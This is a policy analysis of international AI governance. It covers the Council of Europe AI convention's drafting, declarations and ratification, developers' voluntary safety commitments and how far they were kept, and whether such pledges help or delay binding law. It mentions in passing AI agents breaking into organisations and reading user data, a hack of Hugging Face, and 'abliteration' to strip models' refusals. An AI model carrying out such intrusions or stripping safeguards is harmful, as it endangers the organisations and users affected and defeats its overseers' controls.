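EU officials argued for their model until the last weeks, but the AI Act would regulate companies in Europe whatever the treaty required, and EU negotiators knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty too. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU governments thought that attracting many countries mattered more than an ambitious text. A weaker clause would barely reduce their own citizens' protection and might bring in the United States and Japan. It mainly disadvantaged people in countries without their own AI law, where a default duty to regulate companies could have made a real difference.

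Companies had little reason to oppose the convention. Representatives of Meta, Microsoft and IBM attended some of the meetings, and industry asked for a narrow definition of AI and for consistency with existing rules. Hoxtell reports that companies realised early that the treaty would place no new duties directly on them, and that their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. That draft dropped earlier wording that applied the treaty to both public and private actors. The convention is poor evidence that early inclusion wins companies over, because it required almost nothing of them.

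### What the text lost

Four drafts became public during the talks, and comparing the early ones with the final treaty gives a more exact picture of the cost than the interviews do:

| Subject | Drafts of 2022 and early 2023 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered in the same way as public bodies | Each state must address the risks but chooses how |
| Rights of people affected by AI | Specific rights, such as human review of a decision | General duties on states to provide safeguards and remedies |
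| Levels of risk | Three levels, with bans on the most dangerous uses | No levels, and each state decides whether to ban anything |
| Government use of AI | A legal basis, and a check that the use is necessary and proportionate | A duty to respect existing human rights obligations |

Some of these changes may have had little to do with winning signatures. Fixed levels of risk are hard to define, and the EU has struggled to decide which systems count as high-risk under its own law. The talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which government asked for each change. But every change in the table moves from a common rule towards national discretion.

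Civil society groups won some additions. Article 16 requires states to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The explanatory report also mentions environmental assessments, which the EU supported. But according to the same report, the convention is meant to help states apply their existing human rights obligations to AI, not to create new ones. The treaty might require no change from a country that took those obligations seriously and already had suitable laws.

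### Article 3 and the three declarations

Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply the convention to AI used by public authorities and by private actors working for them, such as a company that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and duties to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

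The final text sets no default. Each party has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, so neither Hoxtell's term for this arrangement, "opt-in", nor Javadi's, "opt-out", quite fits. The Commission fought for the declaration requirement, which at least makes each government's choice public.

The second option, taking "other appropriate measures", can require very little, though. The explanatory report's list of measures for carrying out the convention includes non-binding guidance and industry agreements that support self-regulation, so a government could probably meet its duty without passing any law. A government can also amend its declaration at any time, so one that applies the treaty to its companies today could switch to the second option after an election.

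By October 2026, two states and the EU had made declarations. When Norway signed, it declared in one sentence, without qualifications, that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors.

The EU also chose the first option, but said it would do so through the AI Act. Its declaration covers companies that sell AI systems, make them available or use them in the EU. In practice, the EU promised what its law already requires. If it later weakened the AI Act, it would also weaken its implementation of the treaty, although critics could use the treaty to argue in law against going too far.

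Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and didn't say what they would be. Its declaration largely repeats the wording of Article 3, so companies would learn nothing from it about their future duties. The article requires a government to say how it "intends to implement" its obligation, but Ukraine's declaration suggests that naming the option may be enough.

The United States hasn't made a declaration. The article lets governments wait until they ratify, so the Biden administration could sign without one and never had to say publicly what it would ask of American companies.

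### National security, defence and research

The United States wanted the treaty to be stricter on national security than the EU did. American officials argued that it should cover security uses of AI, partly because any country could apply to join. If the treaty covered surveillance by security agencies, a government such as China's would have to accept limits on that surveillance or stay out. The American officials also thought that states that respect human rights shouldn't exempt themselves on security grounds.

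The EU couldn't agree to this because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states, which had insisted on the same exemption in the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on the subject. The United States eventually accepted the exemption. The two strongest negotiators had therefore each removed the commitments their own laws didn't let them make, which left the treaty weak on both companies and security agencies.

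Article 3 doesn't require parties to apply the convention to AI activities that protect their national security. It adds an understanding that such activities will still respect international law and democratic institutions. Civil society groups fought for that wording, but it mostly restates duties that governments already have. A separate paragraph excludes national defence from the treaty.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty might therefore apply to a test in which an AI agent broke into another organisation and read its users' data. But it would normally not cover the training of a dangerous model, which is the stage that the MIRI draft and similar proposals are mainly meant to control.

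AlgorithmWatch and Access Now, two digital rights groups, were among the critics of these gaps. Civil society groups argued that most of the risks to human rights come from AI that companies design and use, so a treaty that left companies out would be largely symbolic. They also warned that governments could use the security exemption to cover abuses. The first objection overlooks the convention's real but vague duty to address risks from private companies. The second is harder to answer, because the convention's article on scope doesn't define national security interests and leaves each government to decide when the exemption applies.

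### One ratification out of five

The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. An entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026. Fifteen of the states are Council members. The other five (the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay) took part in the talks as observers. The other six observers, including Australia and Mexico, hadn't signed.

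Only the EU had ratified the convention. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026. The EU's governments approved the convention in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), dated 21 April. The EU completed ratification at a meeting in Moldova on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

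The Dutch database shows no ratification by Britain, France, Norway or Moldova, and France hasn't signed separately because the EU signed for its members. Some websites give a different account, including an August 2025 update to Werner's (2024) *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, which lists all four countries as having ratified and gives 1 November 2025 as the date the convention would enter into force.

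The EU's way of joining makes the threshold harder to reach. Under the April decision, only the EU itself becomes a party, because the treaty overlaps heavily with EU law. Its 27 member states also belong to the Council of Europe, but they can't supply any of the three ratifications needed from Council members. Those have to come from the other 19 members, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Fifteen of the 19 have signed.

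Four more ratifications would be enough to bring the treaty into force. According to LexBlog, it would take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if all four came in mid-December 2026, the date would be 1 April 2027. In November 2025 Hoxtell thought the treaty would probably enter into force eventually. A delay of two years isn't unusual. The Council's convention on cybercrime had the same threshold and took more than two and a half years, from November 2001 to July 2004, and many countries outside Europe later joined it.

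### Why a weak treaty is still slow to ratify

The convention requires little of governments, yet they have been slow to ratify it, which suggests that the burden of complying isn't the only obstacle. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on work by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, offers some reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, talks between ministries and a review of national law. In Britain, for example, the government must first lay the treaty before Parliament, as Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* explains. Signing is easy and already lets a government present itself as a supporter of human rights in AI.

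Portfolio also suggests that governments may be wary of the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the convention. It will interpret the treaty and could gradually build shared expectations, though it won't be a court and can't impose penalties. Vague wording may therefore have helped win signatures while making ratification less attractive, because a government can't be sure what the broad principles will later require. Nobody has tested this explanation against the simpler one that ratifying the treaty is a low priority.

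Governments also gain little by ratifying. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, but the AI convention has no such penalty. Even countries that haven't signed can use the Council's method for assessing the risks of AI systems. The main benefit reserved for parties is a seat at the Conference.

That seat may be worth more to the first few parties than to later ones. The Conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and the EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its members. If only four other parties had joined by then, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes. Any of the four could block this before the rules were adopted, but a state that joined later would have to accept the rules already in place. If the EU doesn't get its 27 votes, the Commission is supposed to propose letting the member states join individually.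 That fallback can't help the treaty reach five ratifications, because the dispute over votes will only arise after the treaty has entered into force.

### What the concessions bought

The clause on companies helped persuade the United States to sign. President Trump has since cancelled the executive order that the American position relied on, and Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under his administration. Even if it never ratifies, the weaker clause stays in the treaty for everyone else. Without American pressure, the EU might have won its preferred default.

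The concession could still prove worthwhile if Britain, Canada and Japan ratify, since they had wanted the same flexibility, but none had done so by October 2026. Norway hadn't either, although it had accepted, without reservation, the stricter option on companies and later helped to launch the September appeal on frontier models. The only party so far is the EU, for which the treaty changes almost nothing. On this record, lowering a treaty's requirements can attract signatures without giving countries an urgent reason to ratify.

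Negotiators could have asked for more in return. For example, they might have offered the lighter option on companies only to states that ratified within three years, and applied the EU's model to any that joined later. No American president can promise how Congress will vote, but a deadline would have given the other signatories a reason to ratify quickly. It would also have stopped a government from weakening the treaty for others and then not joining it.

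The best argument for the negotiators' choice is that governments can tighten a framework later. The 1985 ozone convention set no limits on chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol did so two years later. The AI convention's preamble likewise allows for further agreements on specific issues. But the ozone protocol followed so quickly because the leading producers of the chemicals had come to want limits, and the United States has made no similar shift toward regulating AI companies.

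The case is only a partial guide to a treaty on frontier AI. The convention protects human rights, and its negotiators weren't trying to prevent a catastrophe or stop a race between rivals. When Norway protects its residents from unfair algorithms, other countries gain little, so they have no strong reason to press Norway to ratify. Under a frontier treaty, the United States and China would each benefit from the other's restraint, so each would have a reason to insist that the other ratify. Ratification might then come faster, if they could agree on a text at all.

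Javadi and Hoxtell both conclude that a UN agreement among more divided countries would be harder to reach. Even the mostly like-minded countries that negotiated the convention couldn't agree on common duties for companies. China took no part, and American officials wanted terms that would have kept China out unless it accepted limits on its security agencies.

A frontier treaty also couldn't use the same compromise on companies, because it would regulate the companies that develop frontier models. If it required parties either to test these models before release or to take "other appropriate measures", one government could set up a testing agency while another cited a pledge its developers had written, and both could claim to comply. The first government would soon want the lighter option too.

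According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, members of the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for a separate agreement on technologies with global security implications. They want the EU to take a leading role and model the agreement on nuclear non-proliferation. Nuclear treaties rely on inspections, which the Council of Europe's convention lacks, and deal directly with the security interests that the convention's negotiators left out.

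## What developers have promised voluntarily and how far they have kept it

A government that chose "other appropriate measures" under the Council of Europe's convention could cite a pledge its developers had written. Whether that protects anyone depends on whether developers keep their pledges. They have made four prominent sets since 2023:

| Promises | Companies | Made to | What developers promised | Deadline | Reporting and checks |
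|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15, then Apple in 2024 | US government | Test models, protect them from theft, share and publish information on risks | None, but companies said they would start at once | No system for monitoring |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | British and South Korean governments | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks exceed its limits | February 2025 for the framework | Each company writes its own framework |
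| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Leading American developers, including Meta | US government | Find and fix safety problems | None for reporting problems | No duty to notify regulators |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 10 at first | The governments and groups that also signed | Disclose risks, support independent testing, be able to shut models down | None | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |

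None of the four is legally binding, so a company that breaks its word mainly risks bad publicity. American regulators could in principle treat a broken public promise as deceiving consumers, but most of these promises are too vague to be much use in court.

### From the White House to Seoul and back

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised to test their models, and have outsiders test them, for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The last two commitments, on research into social risks and on using AI for problems such as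 climate change, were much looser.

The wording left large gaps. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. It did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. The companies meant to follow the commitments until laws covered the same issues, and the commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump cancelled.

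The Seoul commitments, which companies made at an AI summit in May 2024, go further on paper. Each company promised to publish a framework stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and American, European, South Korean and Emirati companies. But each company chooses its own limits and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it loosened its pledge to pause development.

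The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to less than the 2023 commitments did in at least one respect. The earlier commitments included sharing information about risks with governments, but the accord includes no duty to notify regulators. A company could therefore keep its promise by finding and fixing a dangerous fault without telling the government.

### What developers and governments each promised in Paris

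Developers and governments signed the same text in the Paris Call, but it gives them different duties. In the full version, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "commit" to do some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" that others matter.

The main commitments of frontier model developers include disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also include supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A company that already lets outsiders run a few tests could probably meet this commitment without changing what it does.

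The third commitment is to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. This is probably the most useful promise in the text, because it covers internal tests like those behind the 2026 break-ins. But developers commit only to having a shutdown mechanism, and the text doesn't specify what would oblige them to use it. The commitment also applies only to operations within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models.

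Developers merely acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards from open models, including by "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. They also say they are committed to "working on" a governance structure with independent oversight, which leaves open when they will have one.

Governments recognise that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage from AI, including damage that crosses borders, both to protect the people harmed and to give companies legal certainty. They don't undertake to pass such a law, but they do commit to offering secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An employee may be the only person outside a company's management who knows that it has broken a promise, so these channels could do more to expose a breach than anything the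 companies agreed to.

Both sides also promise to create a common framework for evaluating models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and set up a shared public repository. They recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which falls well short of a duty to report.

The strictest sentence in the Paris Call commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. In the European Union, this largely repeats the AI Act's requirements. It requires much less of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft at home, because the United States has no mandatory test for new frontier models.

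### Who signed, and whether Japan did

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: the three American developers, plus Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four research and advocacy groups, including LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads.

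Japan was not one of the six, although the Dutch government's list includes it, along with Britain and Sierra Leone, and Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, counted it among the first endorsers. ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined the meeting online and that her government then declined to join the declaration. Its chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* also quotes Kihara as saying that Japan had decided not to sign.

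The Dutch list most likely counts countries that only attended as signatories. Its nine countries are France and the eight whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to a French statement summarised by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists attendees and signatories separately, and names the same six signatories as Canada does. The declaration stayed open after those six signed, and more leaders had signed by late November.

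The official copies of the text also differ slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas where signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The difference has no legal effect because the declaration isn't legally binding, but it's an awkward start for a project that depends on common standards.

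The United States, China, Google and Meta were the more serious absences from the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, although his government didn't sign. Google and Meta had both signed the Paris Call's predecessor in Seoul two years earlier, so the new agreement started with fewer of the leading developers.

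### Is a promise without enforcement worth having?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement. Stanciuc also noted that it sets no shared limits on risk, so signatories haven't agreed which test results should stop a release. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that voluntary promises had failed before and these would fail too unless regulators followed them up.

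ABC Color reported that the French presidency defended the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. This is hard to accept, because the Seoul commitments had done much the same, and the Paris text cites them. Macron also stressed that participants had agreed on independent evaluation, warnings about serious incidents and developers' responsibility, which is a better argument. Governments can't enforce a test until they have agreed how to run it, and comparable public results would help legislators write a rule later.

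Japan's refusal to sign gives the defenders some indirect support, since it would have had little reason to refuse if governments thought such declarations meant nothing. But a government that is careful about what it signs may still not act on it afterwards, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

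Britain may provide some follow-up. Around the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the government's AI Security Institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute was also due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It is a public body with technical staff, the kind of checker the Paris Call lacks, but companies can decline Burnham's offer too.

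### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed check on whether companies keep such promises is an August 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which covers all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The study splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the White House text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it reports its model's limitations.

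They then searched each company's reports, policies and websites for evidence up to the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They didn't count leaks or news reports. Two of them scored every company on every question, making 480 judgements each. A company got 1 point if its documents showed it had done what the question asked, and 0 otherwise.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76 per cent, before the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The disagreements suggest that the promises are vague, and the researchers name ambiguous wording as a main cause.

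Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67. Nvidia scored 50, and Apple came last with 13, although it signed a year later than most of the others.

The differences between promises were even larger:

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
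| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% on average |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 companies |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies |

The high score for marking AI-generated content is partly due to the scoring method. Half the companies didn't make models that produce sound or images, so they could get the points without doing anything. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 per cent.

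The study gives two figures for the protection of model weights, 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. The lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points, and 11 companies got none. That leaves Amazon and Google, which can have had only one point each. The total is then 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17 per cent.

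### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company that kept a promise without publicising it would therefore score the same as one that broke it. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and a developer might reasonably withhold details of how it protects its weights because they could help a thief. The 17 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that most companies left their weights unprotected.

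Companies have a weaker case for secrecy on other commitments. A reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. Even on securing model weights, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft published something about their practices without revealing much sensitive detail.

Some scores are probably too generous. The researchers gave credit for any reasonable step, even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a US government consortium, whether or not they shared anything about risks there.

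The study also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House may mostly have recorded what those companies were doing anyway. To find out, someone would have to compare the companies' behaviour before and after they signed, or with that of similar companies that never did.

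### Later checks, and what happened to the Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they set a deadline of February 2025. Several companies, including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, published safety frameworks shortly before it. In a review that year, METR listed 12 companies with such frameworks, all Seoul signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so at most nine of the 12 can have published because of the deadline. Eight other signatories weren't on the list, but METR wasn't testing compliance with the Seoul text, and some of the eight might claim to have a framework in another form.

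Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. Campaigners noticed the delay at once, because the company had given a date.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published the model's safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul commitments include public transparency but set no deadline for it after a release, so both sides could defend their reading.

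The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades developers on safety more broadly in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025, none of the eight companies it assessed got more than a C+ overall or more than a D for plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. The grades compare companies with the institute's own idea of good practice, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a low grade.

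A company can also publish an excellent framework and not follow it. To check compliance, an outsider would need to see test results, internal decisions and the reasons for them. None of these public assessments had that access.

### Which promises companies keep

The White House study gives only mixed support for the idea that companies keep precise promises better than vague ones. Companies scored badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, even though this is a specific action that anyone can check. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, which is an equally specific commitment. In support of the idea, only two companies got the point for "empowering" their trust and safety teams, which could mean almost anything.

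Commercial interest fits the results better. Every company described what its models could do, which it also does to sell them. Companies scored well on marking AI-generated content partly because the industry had already developed a common standard, and six of the eight companies concerned helped run the body behind it. Companies did worse on promises that brought costs or scrutiny but few customers.

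Precise commitments still matter because they let outsiders recognise a breach. Critics could show that xAI was late, but they couldn't establish whether Google was. Companies plausibly behave better when others can tell that they have broken a commitment, but there is too little public evidence to measure how much better.

The evidence on deadlines is a little better. The cluster of frameworks published in early 2025 is hard to explain without the Seoul deadline, though preparing for the European AI Act may also have pushed companies to publish them. Deadlines work better for tasks a company can finish, such as writing a document, than for continuing duties, such as keeping model weights secure.

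The case for outside checkers rests mostly on reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute examine their models, and they had the two highest scores. But the agreements themselves earned them a point, and companies that are confident about their safety work may be more willing to agree to an examination. Two companies are far too few to show whether outside examination raised the scores.

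Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did to carry out each part of it and what they would have done anyway. The Paris Call has no such requirement, but its signatories could adopt one without changing the text. Their first reports would be due by 9 May 2027. They could start by naming the independent evaluators they have used, the models those evaluators saw, and the date they last tested their shutdown mechanisms.

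## Whether voluntary commitments lead to binding law or delay it

AI companies have kept their safety promises unevenly, but even a partly kept promise can affect a later treaty. It may make a law on the same subject easier to pass, or persuade voters and legislators that they no longer need one. Both seem to have happened with AI since 2023.

### How a promise can help

Once several developers have published safety frameworks or let outsiders test their models, legislators can see what the work involves and how long it takes. This weakens the common objection that nobody could comply with a new rule. But a testing rule could be easy to follow and still miss dangerous behaviour. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), AI companies and outside evaluators both say that testing is still far from able to ensure that AI systems behave as intended.

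A law also adds less cost for a developer that already keeps a similar promise. If a testing law would cost a developer $10 million a year, and it already spends $8 million of that to keep its promise, the law adds only $2 million. The developer then has less reason to lobby against the law, unless it wants to stay free to cut the testing later.

The company may even start to want the law, because a competitor that promised nothing saves the $8 million. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, describes when companies seek stricter standards for their own products and shows that they can get them by choosing which scientific information to provide. This helps a legislature that wants a stricter rule, but it also gives the company influence over what that rule is. A developer that tests well for biological risks might supply plenty of evidence for a biology test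 and little about the risks it handles badly.

Anthropic has followed roughly this path. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that addressing AI's risks would require both voluntary action by companies and binding action by governments. The company backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far more slowly than AI, and The Decoder reports that he no longer considered transparency enough. He asked for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation probably would not have asked for this, although the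 agency could block its competitors' models too.

Voluntary commitments can also signal good faith to other governments. If American developers already let outsiders examine their models, the US government can propose a testing treaty without asking China to accept something that American companies refuse. But a promise that is easy to make is a weak signal, because a government that planned to race ahead on AI could encourage its companies to make one too. Foreign governments also need a way to check whether the companies keep their promises.

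### How a promise can take the place of a law

The best evidence that voluntary commitments delay binding law comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials, all of whom might demand stricter environmental rules, respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The work on public support for regulation covered six environmental issues.

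Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. It is striking that this held for activists and officials, who might be expected to know how little a modest programme achieves. But the experiments measured what people wanted, and no actual law depended on their answers. They also concerned the environment, and in the case of AI, frequent news of agents breaking into other organisations might keep up the demand for a law whatever companies promised.

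Malhotra explained in an article for his business school, Stanford GSB (2019), that a company may do more than the law requires so that citizens, activists and politicians will believe it is solving the problem itself and regulation is unnecessary.

Voluntary commitments can be worthwhile even if they delay binding law. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, built a model in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cautions that the benefits of self-regulation may be smaller than those of government rules, and that they depend on companies making a genuine effort.

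A voluntary promise can affect a company and the public differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a law would cost a company 10 and has a 60 per cent chance of passing, so the company expects to lose 6. A promise would cost it 2, which would count towards the 10 if the law passed. If the promise cuts the chance of a law to 20 per cent, the company's expected cost falls to 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6.

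Suppose a law is worth 20 to the public, a voluntary promise alone is worth 3, and the promise cuts the chance of a law from 60 to 20 per cent. The public's expected benefit then falls from 0.6 × 20 = 12 to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4. The promise would leave the public better off only if the chance of a law stayed above about 53 per cent, so even a small loss of political support could outweigh its benefit.

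The White House accord of September 2026 resembles the kind of promise that worked best in the experiments, because most of the leading American developers signed it together. NPR described it as a signal that the government would not regulate for now. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But he had opposed regulation well before the accord and would probably have opposed it without the accord. A better test of the accord's effect on legislation will be whether members of Congress who were open to the FRONTIER Act start citing the accord as a reason to wait.

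Voluntary commitments haven't stopped every regulator from acting. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. In his complaint, he calls the company's safety and security promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. If Bonta proves that the promises were deceptive, companies will have a stronger reason to keep theirs, but they may also word new ones more vaguely.

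### From company frameworks to state law

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice in 2024. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have gone well beyond that practice by requiring yearly outside audits and barring developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which turned much of what the leading companies already did into a legal duty. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

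New York's legislature also passed a stricter bill than the one that became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union worked in the opposite order. It passed the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models in 2024, and independent experts then drafted a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how companies can meet them. The three approaches treat the companies' earlier promises differently:

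| Earlier promise | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Kept, and the company must follow it | Kept, and the company must follow it | Kept, but regulators get the full text and the public may see only a summary |
| Share information on risks | Strengthened: report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Strengthened: report within 72 hours | Strengthened: report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
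| Let outsiders test models | Weakened: disclose whether outsiders took part | Much the same as California | Strengthened: the code expects outside tests, with exceptions |
| Stop if risks are too high | Left to each company's framework | Left to each company, after the amendments removed a ban | Kept: signatories agree not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable |

California made the promises more reliable by allowing fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework. But each company still decides how much risk to accept, and the laws don't punish it for writing a weak framework. It can also loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

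The Decoder describes Illinois's SB 315, like the California and New York measures, as a transparency bill. The main duties in California and New York apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether this threshold spares them the burden of complying.

Company practice probably helped these state laws pass, since legislators could say they were asking for little that was new. It may also have limited the laws, because both governors rejected provisions that went much further. But ordinary lobbying could explain those rejections just as well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and they might have defeated it even if nobody had published a safety framework.

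In Europe, a voluntary code can't easily displace the law because the law came first. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. All of them still have to obey the AI Act, and the EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under a treaty, governments could likewise agree on the duties and penalties first, and developers could then help write a code that could change as testing improved.

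### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments have also made voluntary promises to each other before agreeing on a treaty. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but said it would be free to resume if the United States and Britain kept testing. It had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to start one, so the Soviet Union gave up little at first by stopping. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were due to begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped.

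No treaty or inspectorate enforced the moratorium, but it lasted almost three years. It weakened well before it ended. In December 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and did so the next day. It carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever produced, and must have prepared for them during the moratorium. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union, with small underground tests.

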